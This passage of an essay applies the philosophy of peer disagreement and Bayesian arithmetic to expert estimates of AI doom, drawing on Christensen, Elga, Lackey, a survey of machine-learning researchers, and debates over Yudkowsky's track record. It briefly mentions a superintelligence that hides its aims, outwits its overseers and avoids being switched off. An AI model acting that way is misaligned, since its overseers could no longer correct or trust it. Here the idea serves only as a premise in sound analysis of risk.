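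The same discount applies to people who agree with her, and it may matter more for them, since near-certain pessimists are few and many of them learned the argument from the same people. Suppose a researcher would put doom at 80% on her own. She then talks to three pessimists, treats their opinions as independent and multiplies her odds by 7/3 for each, which raises her estimate to 98%. If the correlation between the three is 0.8, they count as little more than one independent opinion, and her estimate should be about 91%. Even 91% is too high if her original 80% also came from them.

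When people agree, they can reasonably become more confident than any of them was at first, an effect that Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. Under a rule they defend, which multiplies the odds together, two people at 90% would both move to about 99%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that this can make sense for opinions about objective chances because the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. For example, two doctors who have each run a different test on the same patient may well be more confident together than either was alone. But pessimists who have read the same essays would be counting the same evidence twice if they applied the rule.

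In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, a January 2023 post, the forecaster Nuño Sempere describes social pressure in these circles to accept one of Soares's arguments outright instead of giving it some probability of being right. Sempere also observes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to think AI more dangerous, and suspects that this is largely because of the company they keep. These are one person's impressions, mostly of the years 2016 to 2019, and Sempere allows that nobody may still hold the views in question.

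According to the post, people who find the case for AI risk ridiculous also tend to leave the debate, since they usually go and do something else rather than spend years writing rebuttals. A member of Sempere's forecasting group compares this to religion, where full-time apologists outnumber full-time critics and so have a polished answer to every common objection. The comparison doesn't show that the pessimists are wrong, because defenders of evolution, as the same forecaster recalls, once had similar collections of answers to creationists. But it does mean that the people who know the arguments best probably lean toward worry to begin with, and most of them give estimates far below near-certainty. Selection works in the other direction inside AI companies, since a person who is nearly certain of doom is less likely to take a job building AI.

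### Dissenters who disagree with one another

Researchers with low doom estimates often reject each other's reasons for optimism. One may rely on alignment by default, another on hard work and a third on warning shots. A pessimist could argue that at least two of the three are wrong about what will save humanity, and that she shouldn't change her estimate because a group this confused disagrees with her.

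Even if a pessimist confidently rejects each of three colleagues' reasons for hope, the chances that each is right add up, because doom requires all three to be wrong. Suppose she gives each a 4% chance of identifying what actually prevents catastrophe. If only one of them can be right, together they have a 12% chance, so she can put doom no higher than 88%.

Dissenters' testimony is weaker evidence when their reasons conflict than when they match, and extending the earlier calculation shows roughly how much weaker. Suppose that if catastrophe is avoidable, exactly one of the three routes works. Each researcher then has a 50% chance of naming the right route, a 10% chance of naming each of the wrong ones and a 30% chance of predicting doom. If doom is coming, each researcher has a 10% chance of naming each route and a 70% chance of predicting doom. The overall chance that a researcher dissents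 is the same as before, 0.7 if catastrophe is avoidable and 0.3 if it isn't. Three dissenters who each name a different route are five times as likely if catastrophe is avoidable (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, against 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). They lower the pessimist's estimate of doom from 98% to about 91%, whereas three who all name the same route lower it to about 54%.

So three dissenters who contradict one another move her estimate about as much as two did when she ignored their reasons. The gap between 91% and 54% is probably too wide, though, because people who give the same reason are more likely to have copied one another than people whose reasons conflict.

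Sempere describes how a community can miss this. Some people who are very worried about AI say that each newcomer has a personal reason for rejecting the case for doom, and that they can persuade each one by talking through that reason. But in each conversation they weigh the whole case for doom against a single objection, when they should compare all the evidence on both sides.

Pessimists can fairly object to adding up the probabilities of the three routes, because their reasons for dismissing the routes may be connected. If a superintelligence could hide its aims and outwit whoever was checking it, then well-meaning behavior in training, hard work on alignment and small warning accidents could all be useless for the same reason. A pessimist who is sure of that premise can give the three routes a combined probability much lower than 12%. But her estimate then depends heavily on that premise,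 and her colleagues' dissent is a reason to doubt it in particular.

### How much weight one's own model can bear

People who distrust calculations about dissenters can reach a similar result by asking how sure they are of their own way of thinking. Sempere distinguishes the probability that a model or argument gives from the probability a person should hold all things considered. To get the second, a person must ask whether the model or argument is roughly correct and what the risk would be if it isn't. Sempere has the impression that some of the most convinced people skip this step.

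Suppose the pessimist's own model of AI development gives a 99% chance of doom, and her rivals' model gives 25%. If she gives her own model a weight w, her overall estimate is 99w + 25(1 − w) percent. This is 62% at equal weights, 84% with 80% of the weight on her own model, and 92% with 90%. To stay above 95%, she has to give her own model about 95% of the weight (70 ÷ 74), and to report 98% she has to give it nearly 99%.

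The number her rivals give makes little difference. If their model gave 5%, she would need a weight of about 96% on her own to stay above 95%, and if it gave 60%, she would need about 90%. Near-certainty is fragile because a model at 99% has almost no room above it, so nearly any error in it will overstate the risk of doom. Sempere similarly argues that the higher an estimate is, the more unforeseen events should pull it toward 50%.

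Ninety-five percent is a lot of confidence in a general picture of a technology that nobody has built. Sempere points out that much of the early thinking about AI risk imagined systems quite unlike today's, such as mathematically ideal reasoners or programs that rewrite their own rules. Some of those worries apply to systems trained on large amounts of data, but it isn't obvious which ones. The skeptics' models have problems too. In the same post, Sempere gave only a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, which looks far too low given how fast AI has progressed since then. That is a reason to take the pessimists' picture more seriously than Sempere did, but it also shows that an informed and careful person's model can fail within a few years.

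A pessimist can give weight to rival models and keep her near-certain estimate if the ones she finds plausible also end in doom. Many people in the field argue that things can go wrong in many ways, so refuting one story about doom doesn't refute the others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead broke the danger down into a series of steps that all have to happen, a method that tends to give lower numbers. Soares has argued that this method is biased toward low answers. Sempere thinks the danger does depend on several things all happening, but suggests giving some probability both to that and to Soares's being right about the bias. A pessimist who follows this advice is again mixing two views, and to stay near-certain she again needs to put about 95% of the weight on the one that gives 99%.

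### What the same arithmetic asks of optimists

All of these calculations would also raise a very low estimate. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. He multiplies the chances that things go wrong at each of five stages, a procedure Soares considers biased. He also admits that people he respects give much higher figures, including the researcher Carl Shulman, at 20%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland, at one in three. He asks himself whether he is really confident, at odds of ten to one, that Shulman's number is unreasonable.

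If he were confident at exactly those odds, and gave Shulman's figure the remaining one chance in eleven, his estimate would rise by well over half, to about 4.2%, even though he thinks his colleague is very probably wrong. To stay below 5% when his rivals' model gives 30%, he would have to put more than 90% of the weight on his own. He illustrates the effect himself with someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 1%, and gives a 2% chance that the right answer is 30% and an 8% chance that it is zero. That person's estimate should rise to 1.5%, even though they think zero is four times as likely as 30%.

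Bentham's Bulldog resists moving much further. He thinks he would still end up near his own estimate after allowing for reasonable doubt about each stage, and he notes that people with high estimates of AI doom often have unusual opinions on other subjects. But he doesn't think an estimate closer to 30% would be crazy. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who began with the same assumptions would have to keep adjusting until they agreed, but real researchers on both sides stop well short of that. Under the assumptions used for the pessimist, three independent colleagues who predicted doom would move Bentham's Bulldog from 2.6% to about 25%. If all three had learned the case for doom from Yudkowsky, they would count as little more than one, and he could stop at around 6% or 7%.

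## Discounting colleagues who seem to have missed a key argument

A pessimist may reply that these calculations wrongly treat the dissenters as her equals, because they haven't understood why alignment is hard. If she is right, most of the arithmetic is irrelevant. She may think, for example, that they have missed instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI with almost any aim will do better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Someone who has never considered this may suppose that an AI is safe as long as nobody gives it a hostile aim. If a colleague's 25% estimate depends on missing an argument like this, she can reasonably give it little weight. But she has to show that he has missed the argument, and often her only evidence is that he disagrees with her.

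### What Independence rules out

The usual wording of Independence comes from Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Under this principle, when I judge how far to trust someone else's opinion in deciding whether to change mine, I must leave out the arguments that led me to my view. This is meant to stop me from reasoning that I'm right, so anyone who disagrees with me must be wrong, and I can ignore them however reliable they usually are. Anyone could reason this way about anyone who disagreed with them, so even an amateur could dismiss every expert in a field.

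Under Independence, people may still use facts about how each side reasoned, such as how long they spent, what they read and whether they had been drinking. A pessimist may point out that she has worked on alignment for fifteen years and her colleague started last spring. But she may not argue that he must be confused if he thinks training for helpfulness will produce a helpful AI, because her belief that it won't is part of the reasoning that led her to 98%.

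Kelly writes in *Online Papers* that there is good reason to reject the principle. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to Christensen's wording and proposes a revision meant to avoid them. The critics' best-known cases involve people whom nobody would take seriously, so their relevance to AI risk depends on whether the reason for dismissing those people also applies to alignment researchers.

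### The colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines working out with Harry, a colleague of six years, how many people from their department will attend a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two others on Thursday, so she counts four. Harry replies that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lackey thinks she should stay as sure of the sum as before and think much less of Harry's arithmetic. Yet her only reason to doubt Harry seems to be his answer, which she may not use under Independence.

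Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, concludes that how much a disagreement should move someone depends partly on how confident they were entitled to be beforehand and partly on what they know about their own situation. This view is attractive to a pessimist because, if her case for doom is strong enough, she can treat dissent as a sign that something is wrong with the dissenter.

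Christensen agrees that Lackey should dismiss Harry, but thinks she can do so without breaking Independence. Two sober, sincere adults almost never disagree about 2 + 2, so when two people do disagree about it, the most likely explanations are strange ones, such as that one of them is joking, lying for fun, drugged or ill. Lackey can rule out most of these for herself, because she knows she isn't joking and remembers taking no drugs, but she can't rule them out for Harry. This reasoning doesn't rely on the answer being 4, so she could have written the reasoning down before doing the sum.

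Being surer of my own state of mind than of my friend's gives me much more reason to blame her for a disagreement only when ordinary slips are rarer than jokes or illness. To use invented numbers, suppose there is one chance in a thousand that she is joking or unwell, and one in ten thousand that I am unwell without noticing. We both do a sum in our heads, and each of us makes an ordinary slip 5% of the time. If our answers differ, there is a 50.4% chance that the mistake is hers. If we have both checked so carefully that an ordinary slip happens only once in 100,000 sums, that chance rises to 90%.

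A capable colleague can put the risk at 25% without being drunk or insincere. Ordinary error in forecasting superintelligence is surely far more common than 5%, so a pessimist gains almost nothing from knowing that she is sober and sincere. Christensen observes that people almost never disagree about beliefs like 2 + 2 = 4, and says that being reasonable in standing firm on those beliefs gives no reason to stand firm on controversial questions.

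Being very confident beforehand is also not enough reason to discount someone who disagrees, as Christensen shows with a lottery example. You hold one of a million tickets, and your entry number is the sum of three six-digit numbers printed on it. Before I look, I am almost certain you have lost. I add the numbers, find that the total doesn't match the winning number, and become even more certain. Then you do the same sum and say you've won. My confidence was far above 98%, but I shouldn't conclude that you are bad at adding.

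If you did win, a one-in-a-million event has happened and I have made a slip. If you didn't, you have made a slip that happened to produce the winning number out of roughly a million possible wrong totals. Either case requires a slip and a one-in-a-million coincidence, so they are about equally likely, provided you are honest and slips are random. This cancels out my initial confidence that you hadn't won. A pessimist therefore can't infer from her 98% estimate alone that her colleague made the mistake. She has to ask how easily each of them could have made a mistake that would produce this disagreement.

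She may find his estimate absurd. Elga discusses a similar case in which two friends split a modest dinner bill, and one calculates that each owes $28 while the other calculates $280. The first friend can favor his own answer if he would have said in advance that answers he finds insane usually turn out to be wrong. But neither has an advantage if the second friend finds $28 just as insane and each has had to back down in about half of their past disputes like this. The incredulity is also mutual in the AI debate, where some pessimists find single-digit estimates absurd and Neel Nanda calls a figure above 98% unreasonable.

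### The Holocaust denier and the man in the foil hat

Kelly's main example against Independence is a Holocaust denier. I have a great deal of evidence that the Holocaust happened, and I meet a man who denies it because he is grossly ignorant of that evidence. Kelly argues that if I have to set my evidence aside, I have little basis for dismissing him and would have to move a long way toward his view, which would be a ridiculous result.

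However, I can find out that the man is ignorant without assuming that he is wrong, by asking which documents and histories he has read. If he has read none, he is badly informed whatever the truth turns out to be, and I can say so without violating Independence.

Christensen gives an example in which even this is difficult. A man in an aluminum foil hat tells him that most people are completely deluded, and that Elvis appeared in his morning waffle to explain that only people in foil hats can think straight. The man disputes nearly everything Christensen believes, including that Christensen is sane, so Christensen has hardly any neutral facts by which to judge him. Christensen considers a rule under which he must move toward someone's view unless he has independent reason to think himself the better judge. He rejects it because it would require him to take the man seriously. He prefers a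 rule under which he must move only to the extent that he has good independent reason to think the other person is as well informed as he is and as likely to have reasoned correctly. With almost no neutral facts, he has no such reason in the man's case.

Under the preferred rule, a pessimist can dismiss the man in the hat, and probably a Holocaust denier who has read the documents, but not alignment researchers. She has plenty of neutral reasons to rate many of these colleagues highly. She knows their published work and how long they have studied the problem, and she would want their advice on most technical questions about AI. None of this depends on whether alignment is as hard as she thinks.

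### Expecting to be right when colleagues disagree

A pessimist could instead concede that her colleagues are generally as reliable as she is, but say that when they disagree with her about doom, she is probably right. They would then be her likelihood peers but not her conditional peers, like Taylor in the encyclopedia's global warming example.

In that example, I can be confident that Taylor would be the one mistaken only because I expect her to agree with me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that she knows the scientific consensus about as well as I do and respects it about as much. Her denial would greatly surprise me, and the most likely explanation would be that her judgment had failed this time.

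Suppose a pessimist who reasons this way puts doom at 98% and thinks capable researchers get questions like this right 90% of the time. She should then expect about 88% of them to predict doom (0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1). Only nine of the 59 Summit respondents gave a probability of 70% or more. The survey asked a somewhat different question of an unrepresentative group, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

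Her prediction has failed, so she has to revise something. The failure is evidence both that researchers are less reliable on this subject than she thought and that doom is less likely. If she only lowers her opinion of her colleagues and keeps her own estimate at 98%, she is assuming her answer is right in order to explain why so few people share it. With Taylor, I can keep my confidence because I expect to need that excuse about once in a lifetime.

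### People who disagree about everything nearby

Elga accepts Independence but thinks that it requires less in most real controversies than the restaurant case suggests. He imagines two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. When Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, her opinions on the other questions still lead her to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. So Ann never considered Beth a peer on this subject, however clever and well read she thinks Beth is.

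Elga argues that Ann cannot assess how good a judge Beth is by setting aside the whole cluster of questions. The cluster makes up so much of Ann's moral outlook that, without it, there is no fact about what she would think of Beth's judgment. A long multiplication stands alone, so Ann can ignore her own answer to one and still know how well Beth does at others.

Alignment researchers also disagree about clusters of related questions. These include takeoff speed (how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it), generalization (whether an AI that behaves well in training will also behave well in situations unlike any it was trained on), and whether AI systems can be trusted to do much of the alignment research. Suppose a pessimist expects a fast takeoff, poor generalization and little useful help from AI, and a colleague expects the opposite on all three. Following Elga,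 she could say that she would have expected his judgment on doom to be wrong before she heard his estimate.

But these questions are tied much more closely to doom than the existence of souls is to the abortion debate, because they are steps in her own argument. Her estimate is 98% largely because she expects that good behavior in training won't last and that AI help will come too late. If she trusts her colleague's judgment less for denying those things, she relies on the reasoning behind her initial belief, which Independence forbids. Elga's argument would help her only if setting that reasoning aside left her with no opinion of her colleague at all.

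Christensen doubts that this is true even of Ann, who may know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. Alignment researchers have much more in common than Ann and Beth do. They read the same experiments, know how developers train models, reason in probabilities, and mostly agree that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone. Elga himself says that two people who share much of their outlook and disagree only about one issue and a few closely related ones may well be peers or nearly so, in which case each must give the other's view significant weight.

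Christensen also thinks the pressure to compromise weakens gradually as a dispute widens, because the two sides share less neutral ground from which to judge each other. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* On Christensen's account, a pessimist who disagrees with LeCun about nearly every step of her argument can give his opinion less weight than that of Buck Shlegeris, who shares much of her view of the danger.

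### When repeated disagreement counts against someone

Under Independence, a long series of disagreements can still be a reason to trust someone less. Christensen gives the example of almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1%, from a careless publisher called Acme, are right only 1% of the time. I have excellent reason to think that mine is a good one. I look up a fact, and a stranger's almanac disagrees. If the question is true-or-false, my confidence in my almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. But two good almanacs would practically never disagree seventeen times in a row, so if the stranger's also disagrees with mine about the next sixteen facts, I should conclude that it is an Acme and go back to trusting mine, even on the first fact.

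I have used only the number of disagreements and my earlier evidence about the publisher, without assuming that any of my almanac's seventeen answers is correct. A pessimist might hope to reason the same way about a colleague who disagrees with her on takeoff, generalization, AI help and warning shots.

The comparison fails partly because Christensen's seventeen facts are largely independent of one another, while a single difference of opinion can produce all four of the pessimist's disagreements with her colleague. If she thinks a capable AI would hide its aims and her colleague thinks it couldn't, they will probably also disagree about whether good behavior in training lasts, whether people can trust AI to help, and whether small accidents will give warning. The four disagreements therefore count for little more than one.

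The almanac case also depends on bad almanacs being rare and on mine not being the odd one out. If I compared mine with ten strangers' and nine of them agreed with one another about all seventeen facts but disagreed with mine, I would have to conclude that I owned the unreliable Acme, however much I trusted my bookseller. Near-certain pessimists are a small minority among researchers who know the arguments. If they treat broad disagreement as a sign that someone's judgment is badly off, they should worry that it is theirs. The researchers who disagree with them share evidence and influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine separately researched almanacs, but this only reduces the worry.

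### The homeopath's argument for sleeping pills

Some effective altruists have defended a looser rule in online debates about when to defer to experts. Suppose I want to know whether sleeping pills work. Everyone agrees that I may exclude homeopaths when choosing whom to trust, because of their views about medicine in general. Now suppose I have accepted Geoff and Hilda as equally good judges, and Geoff then supports his opinion about sleeping pills with homeopathic arguments. It would be odd if I could hold homeopathy against him when he applied it to other drugs but not when he applied it to sleeping pills. So what people say about the disputed question can sometimes affect whether I should count them as peers.

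Critics object that if I discount Geoff's opinion because of how he reasons about homeopathy, I am favoring my own opinion because it is mine. Defenders answer that I discount him because his reasoning is bad, not because I believe it is. If I turned out to be wrong about homeopathy, I would agree that I shouldn't have discounted him.

That answer is correct, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell whether they are wrong. A man who believes that a country grows rich by importing less than it exports, and who dismisses every trade economist for denying it, would give the same answer. The defenders grant that people could abuse their rule, and blame the abuse on bad reasoning rather than on the rule. But Independence exists largely for people who can't see the flaws in their own reasoning.

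Geoff's case is convincing because I don't have to rely on my own opinion about sleeping pills. Doctors and chemists tested homeopathy independently of Geoff's views on insomnia. A pessimist can likewise discount an alignment argument when researchers on both sides recognize it as a mistake. If someone says that AI can't be dangerous because it isn't conscious, moderates will reject the argument as quickly as she does, so she can give that person's low estimate less weight. But she can't discount someone's estimate in this way for expecting useful help from AI, because she and the moderates disagree about whether that is a mistake.

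### Closed camps

If people could discount anyone who disagreed with them on enough related questions, each side in a controversy could end up listening only to itself. A pessimist would count other pessimists as peers, find that nearly all of them agreed with her, and become more confident. A researcher who puts the chance of doom at 5% could do the same. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* illustrates the harm with two paleontologists, Jack and Jill. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, her disagreement gives him no reason to reexamine his position, look for more evidence or develop better ways of assessing what he has.

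Elga replies that people should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. His rule covers only how much the disagreement itself should move them when they don't know the other person's reasons or find them unconvincing. He also points out that few people agree with their own camp about everything, so most will find some near-peers outside it. Both points are fair, but someone who has already decided a critic's judgment is poor will rarely read the critic's arguments with much care.

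A pessimist who uses Elga's argument to reject the moderates as unqualified can't consistently count her fellow pessimists as independent confirmation. If she chose her peers partly because they share her views on takeoff and generalization, she should have expected them to agree with her about doom, so their agreement is very little evidence for it. Her own reasoning would then have to justify the 98% estimate alone.

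A moderate can also exclude pessimists, by saying that they have been wrong about a whole cluster of related questions and so were never peers. Both can follow Elga's rule correctly and ignore each other indefinitely. At least one of them will be badly wrong and will have no way to discover it by following the rule.

### Never met the argument, or met it and rejected it

People who say that a dissenter has "missed" an argument may mean that he has never come across it, or that he knows it but doesn't see how strong it is. *BELIEF IN THE FACE OF CONTROVERSY* distinguishes two corresponding reasons for ignoring a disagreement. I can ignore a disagreement about which city is the capital of Maine because I know I have better evidence, and one with a child doing his homework who denies that five plus seven is twelve because I have better judgment.

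A pessimist can usually check whether a colleague has encountered an argument, by reading his work or asking him, without assuming that the argument is good. If he has never heard of instrumental convergence, his low estimate reflects roughly what a clever person thinks before considering it, which she already knows from her own earlier views. She can also explain the argument to him in an afternoon.

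If he then understands the argument and still says 25%, she can no longer claim to be better informed. She has to claim better judgment, which isn't obvious here the way it is when an adult and a child disagree about arithmetic. She may feel that she sees something she can't fully put into words, but he may feel the same. Her evidence that he has judged badly is likely to be that he rejected a good argument, but whether the argument is good is what they disagree about.

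A pessimist can easily slide from a charge she can check to one she can't. She begins by saying that critics haven't read the arguments. When a critic turns out to have read them, she says he hasn't really understood them. When he explains them accurately, she says he hasn't taken them seriously. By then she counts only agreement as understanding, so her claim that nobody who understands the problem disagrees with her is true by definition. Yampolskiy's remark that he has met no real counterargument so far may have the same problem, since it depends on what he would accept as real.

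### How much AI experts know about alignment

Some evidence supports the charge that one group has never encountered the arguments. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of AI experts. Most of them had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied (about 10%) rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

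Many of the experts Field surveyed knew little about safety research. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the true figure is higher because some of the 63% knew the name. Even so, most of these experts knew next to nothing about one of the main arguments for AI risk.

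The people least familiar with the safety ideas were also the least concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

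The evidence that researchers disagree because some have missed a key argument is modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Among those who knew the idea well or fairly well, 29% still believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. People may also read about safety because they are already worried, rather than become worried by reading about it.

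Field tried to test directly whether reading changes opinions. Each participant read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to show that the warnings had any effect. One short passage can't convey much of a long argument, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. Still, if most skeptics were simply missing an argument, one might have expected a clearer change.

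The survey supports discounting the views of some outsiders. A machine learning professor who has barely heard of instrumental convergence and thinks the risk is negligible is not a peer on this question, and a pessimist can establish that without assuming her own view is right. The professor is like the colleague in the earlier calculation who would probably hold a benign view even if doom were coming. Five such dissenters lower the pessimist's estimate only from 98% to about 96%.

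The survey gives her no such reason to discount alignment researchers. Only 9.3% of the respondents worked on AI safety, and most of those came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. That percentage implies ten people out of 111, but the group's published average scores all fit a group of seven. These respondents knew the safety ideas better than the academics and engineers did. They also strongly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Field asked about agreement with statements rather than probabilities, so the answers don't show whether these respondents would have put doom at 20% or at 98%.

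The dissenters who matter most to a pessimist are people like Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Leike, who work on these problems for a living and have plainly met the arguments. Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A moderate could therefore turn the charge of unfamiliarity against some pessimists, and say they know the theory of superintelligence better than the behavior of the systems people actually build.

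Some of the answers are probably out of date. Among all respondents, 42% agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about, and fewer would say so after the past year's results in mathematics. But experts who now expect such AI sooner have not necessarily learned anything about alignment.

### Testing whether a dissenter has understood

A pessimist who suspects that a colleague has missed something could ask him to restate her argument until she accepts his version as fair. If he leaves out a step, she has found a gap that both of them can see. But she is the judge, and she may feel that no version is quite right unless its writer sounds persuaded. A stricter test would mix his summary with summaries by people who believe the argument, remove the names, and ask other researchers which ones came from believers. If they can't pick his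 out, he understands the argument well enough.

The pessimist should take the same test by trying to state her colleague's position in a form he recognizes. If she can't, she may be the one who has missed an argument. Rob Bensinger would have failed this test when he first described MacAskill's position on policy.

She could also ask him which step he rejects, and why. Someone who only vaguely understands an argument tends to object to its conclusion or to something its defenders never said. But Greenblatt distinguishes a narrow and a broad reading of the pessimists' thesis and directs his doubts at the broad one, so he has not overlooked the argument, though he may be wrong.

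A pessimist can also test whether a colleague has missed an argument by predicting how he will respond to it. Suppose she is 80% sure that his low estimate of doom comes from not knowing the argument. She thinks hearing it has a 90% chance of raising his estimate a lot if she is right, and a 10% chance if she is wrong. She explains it to him, and his estimate goes from 25% to only 27%. Her confidence that ignorance was the explanation should fall from 80% to about 31%. If she writes the prediction down first, she will find it harder to decide afterward that he wasn't listening.

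The pessimist has to apply the same standard to people who agree with her. If she ignores dissenters who can't explain instrumental convergence, she should also ignore supporters who can't, including anyone who puts doom at 99% because a friend does. She should also decide who has understood the problem before she learns their estimates. She could have colleagues write out the main arguments on both sides without giving a number, mark the answers, and only then ask for their probabilities. If everyone who passed gave an estimate above 90%, she would have good evidence that the dissenters were missing something. If their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, like those of the Summit respondents, she would need another reason to discount the low ones.

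## Using track records to decide whose opinion counts

Even if a pessimist accepts that her colleagues understand the argument, she can still ask how often they have been right. Christensen's two meteorologists were peers because their track records were equally good. If one had been right far more often, the other should have shifted her forecast further towards his, and both could have agreed on this without knowing whether it would rain. Even a strict conciliationist accepts this weighting, because one can count a colleague's correct forecasts without assuming anything about how hard alignment is, which satisfies Independence.

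The two researchers also have to agree on which forecasts count. If a pessimist uses her theory of AI to count her colleague's failed forecasts but dismiss her own, she is relying on the disputed reasoning again. They could avoid this by choosing the questions together before looking up who did well on them.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay that treated doom as virtually certain, and it frightened many readers. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that these readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages.

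Garfinkel's first example is from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20 and expected nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom to arrive by 2010. Yudkowsky thought that people would almost certainly misuse it and that extinction would follow by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and the institute at first planned to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also backed a new programming language, Flare, whose developers expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

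The third example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights and little computing power to write an AI that can reprogram itself and soon take over the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and AI has since advanced by using enormous amounts of both. Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

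This third forecast bears most directly on doom. If AI leaps from harmless to unstoppable in a basement, developers get only one try, and nobody outside has time to react. Garfinkel points out that early presentations of AI risk often started from a sudden leap and based the rest of the argument on it. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when in Garfinkel's view the argument still had important gaps.

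Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that a full review would make a better impression. He also put the chance that he would later want to correct something in the post at about 50%. Selected examples can show that someone is capable of serious overconfidence, but measuring how often they are wrong would require counting their successes as well, and doing the same for the moderates.

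One commenter objected that half the examples were more than 15 years old, and that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Yudkowsky had also presented the 2001 forecast as only a guess that depended on funding. The commenter still expected a sudden takeoff and was confident they could write a more damaging list about any other leading effective altruist. Another replied that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. But people who visibly learn from a mistake are less likely to repeat it, and Yudkowsky has written about his own. He mocked "a certain teenaged futurist" who expected a nanotechnology war before 2015 and gave no probabilities.

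Garfinkel later conceded that he had done little to weigh this record against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights, and that he might drop an example about a theoretical argument for AI risk. But he still saw a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He rejected a comparison between the nanotechnology forecast and a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had devoted years to the forecast and it closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI. The first person to take an idea seriously is also not always the best judge of whether it is true, since people can be early because they are more confident than the evidence justifies.

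Yudkowsky's mistakes don't count against a pessimist who reached a 98% estimate of doom by her own reasoning and never forecast anything about nanotechnology. They weaken her estimate only to the extent that she accepts steps in the argument on his authority or counts his agreement as support.

### Weighing worldviews instead of numbers

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. People who break new ground make big claims, some of which will be wrong, while people with spotless records have often claimed very little. Ngo added that scoring people on their predictions favors those who report a cautious average of everyone's views over those who say what their own reasoning implies. A community that rewards this averaging ends up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others. A pessimist counting dissenters therefore also has reason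 to ask how many of the well-calibrated moderates reached their estimates independently.

Ngo proposed correcting Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence and then giving real weight to his worldview as a whole. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the few key claims behind his research, and Ngo puts them at 10%. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, gives it a weight of 30%, and assumes everyone else shares his own 10%. The result is about 20% (0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10), which is about twice Ngo's own figure but less than a quarter of Yudkowsky's.

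Rohin Shah, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that exact probabilities matter to anyone making decisions now. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000, so that work loses nearly all its value as a way to save humanity. If the chance is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value. Ngo replied that funders should ask which policies follow from each worldview and divide their money among them, instead of averaging probabilities question by question.

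Under that scheme, a funder who gave the pessimists' worldview a weight of 20% might reasonably pay for many of their projects. But being willing to fund a worldview isn't a reason to adopt its probabilities. Ngo and Shah both thought Yudkowsky's numbers were too high, though they disagreed about nearly everything else in the exchange.

### How far forecasters underestimated AI

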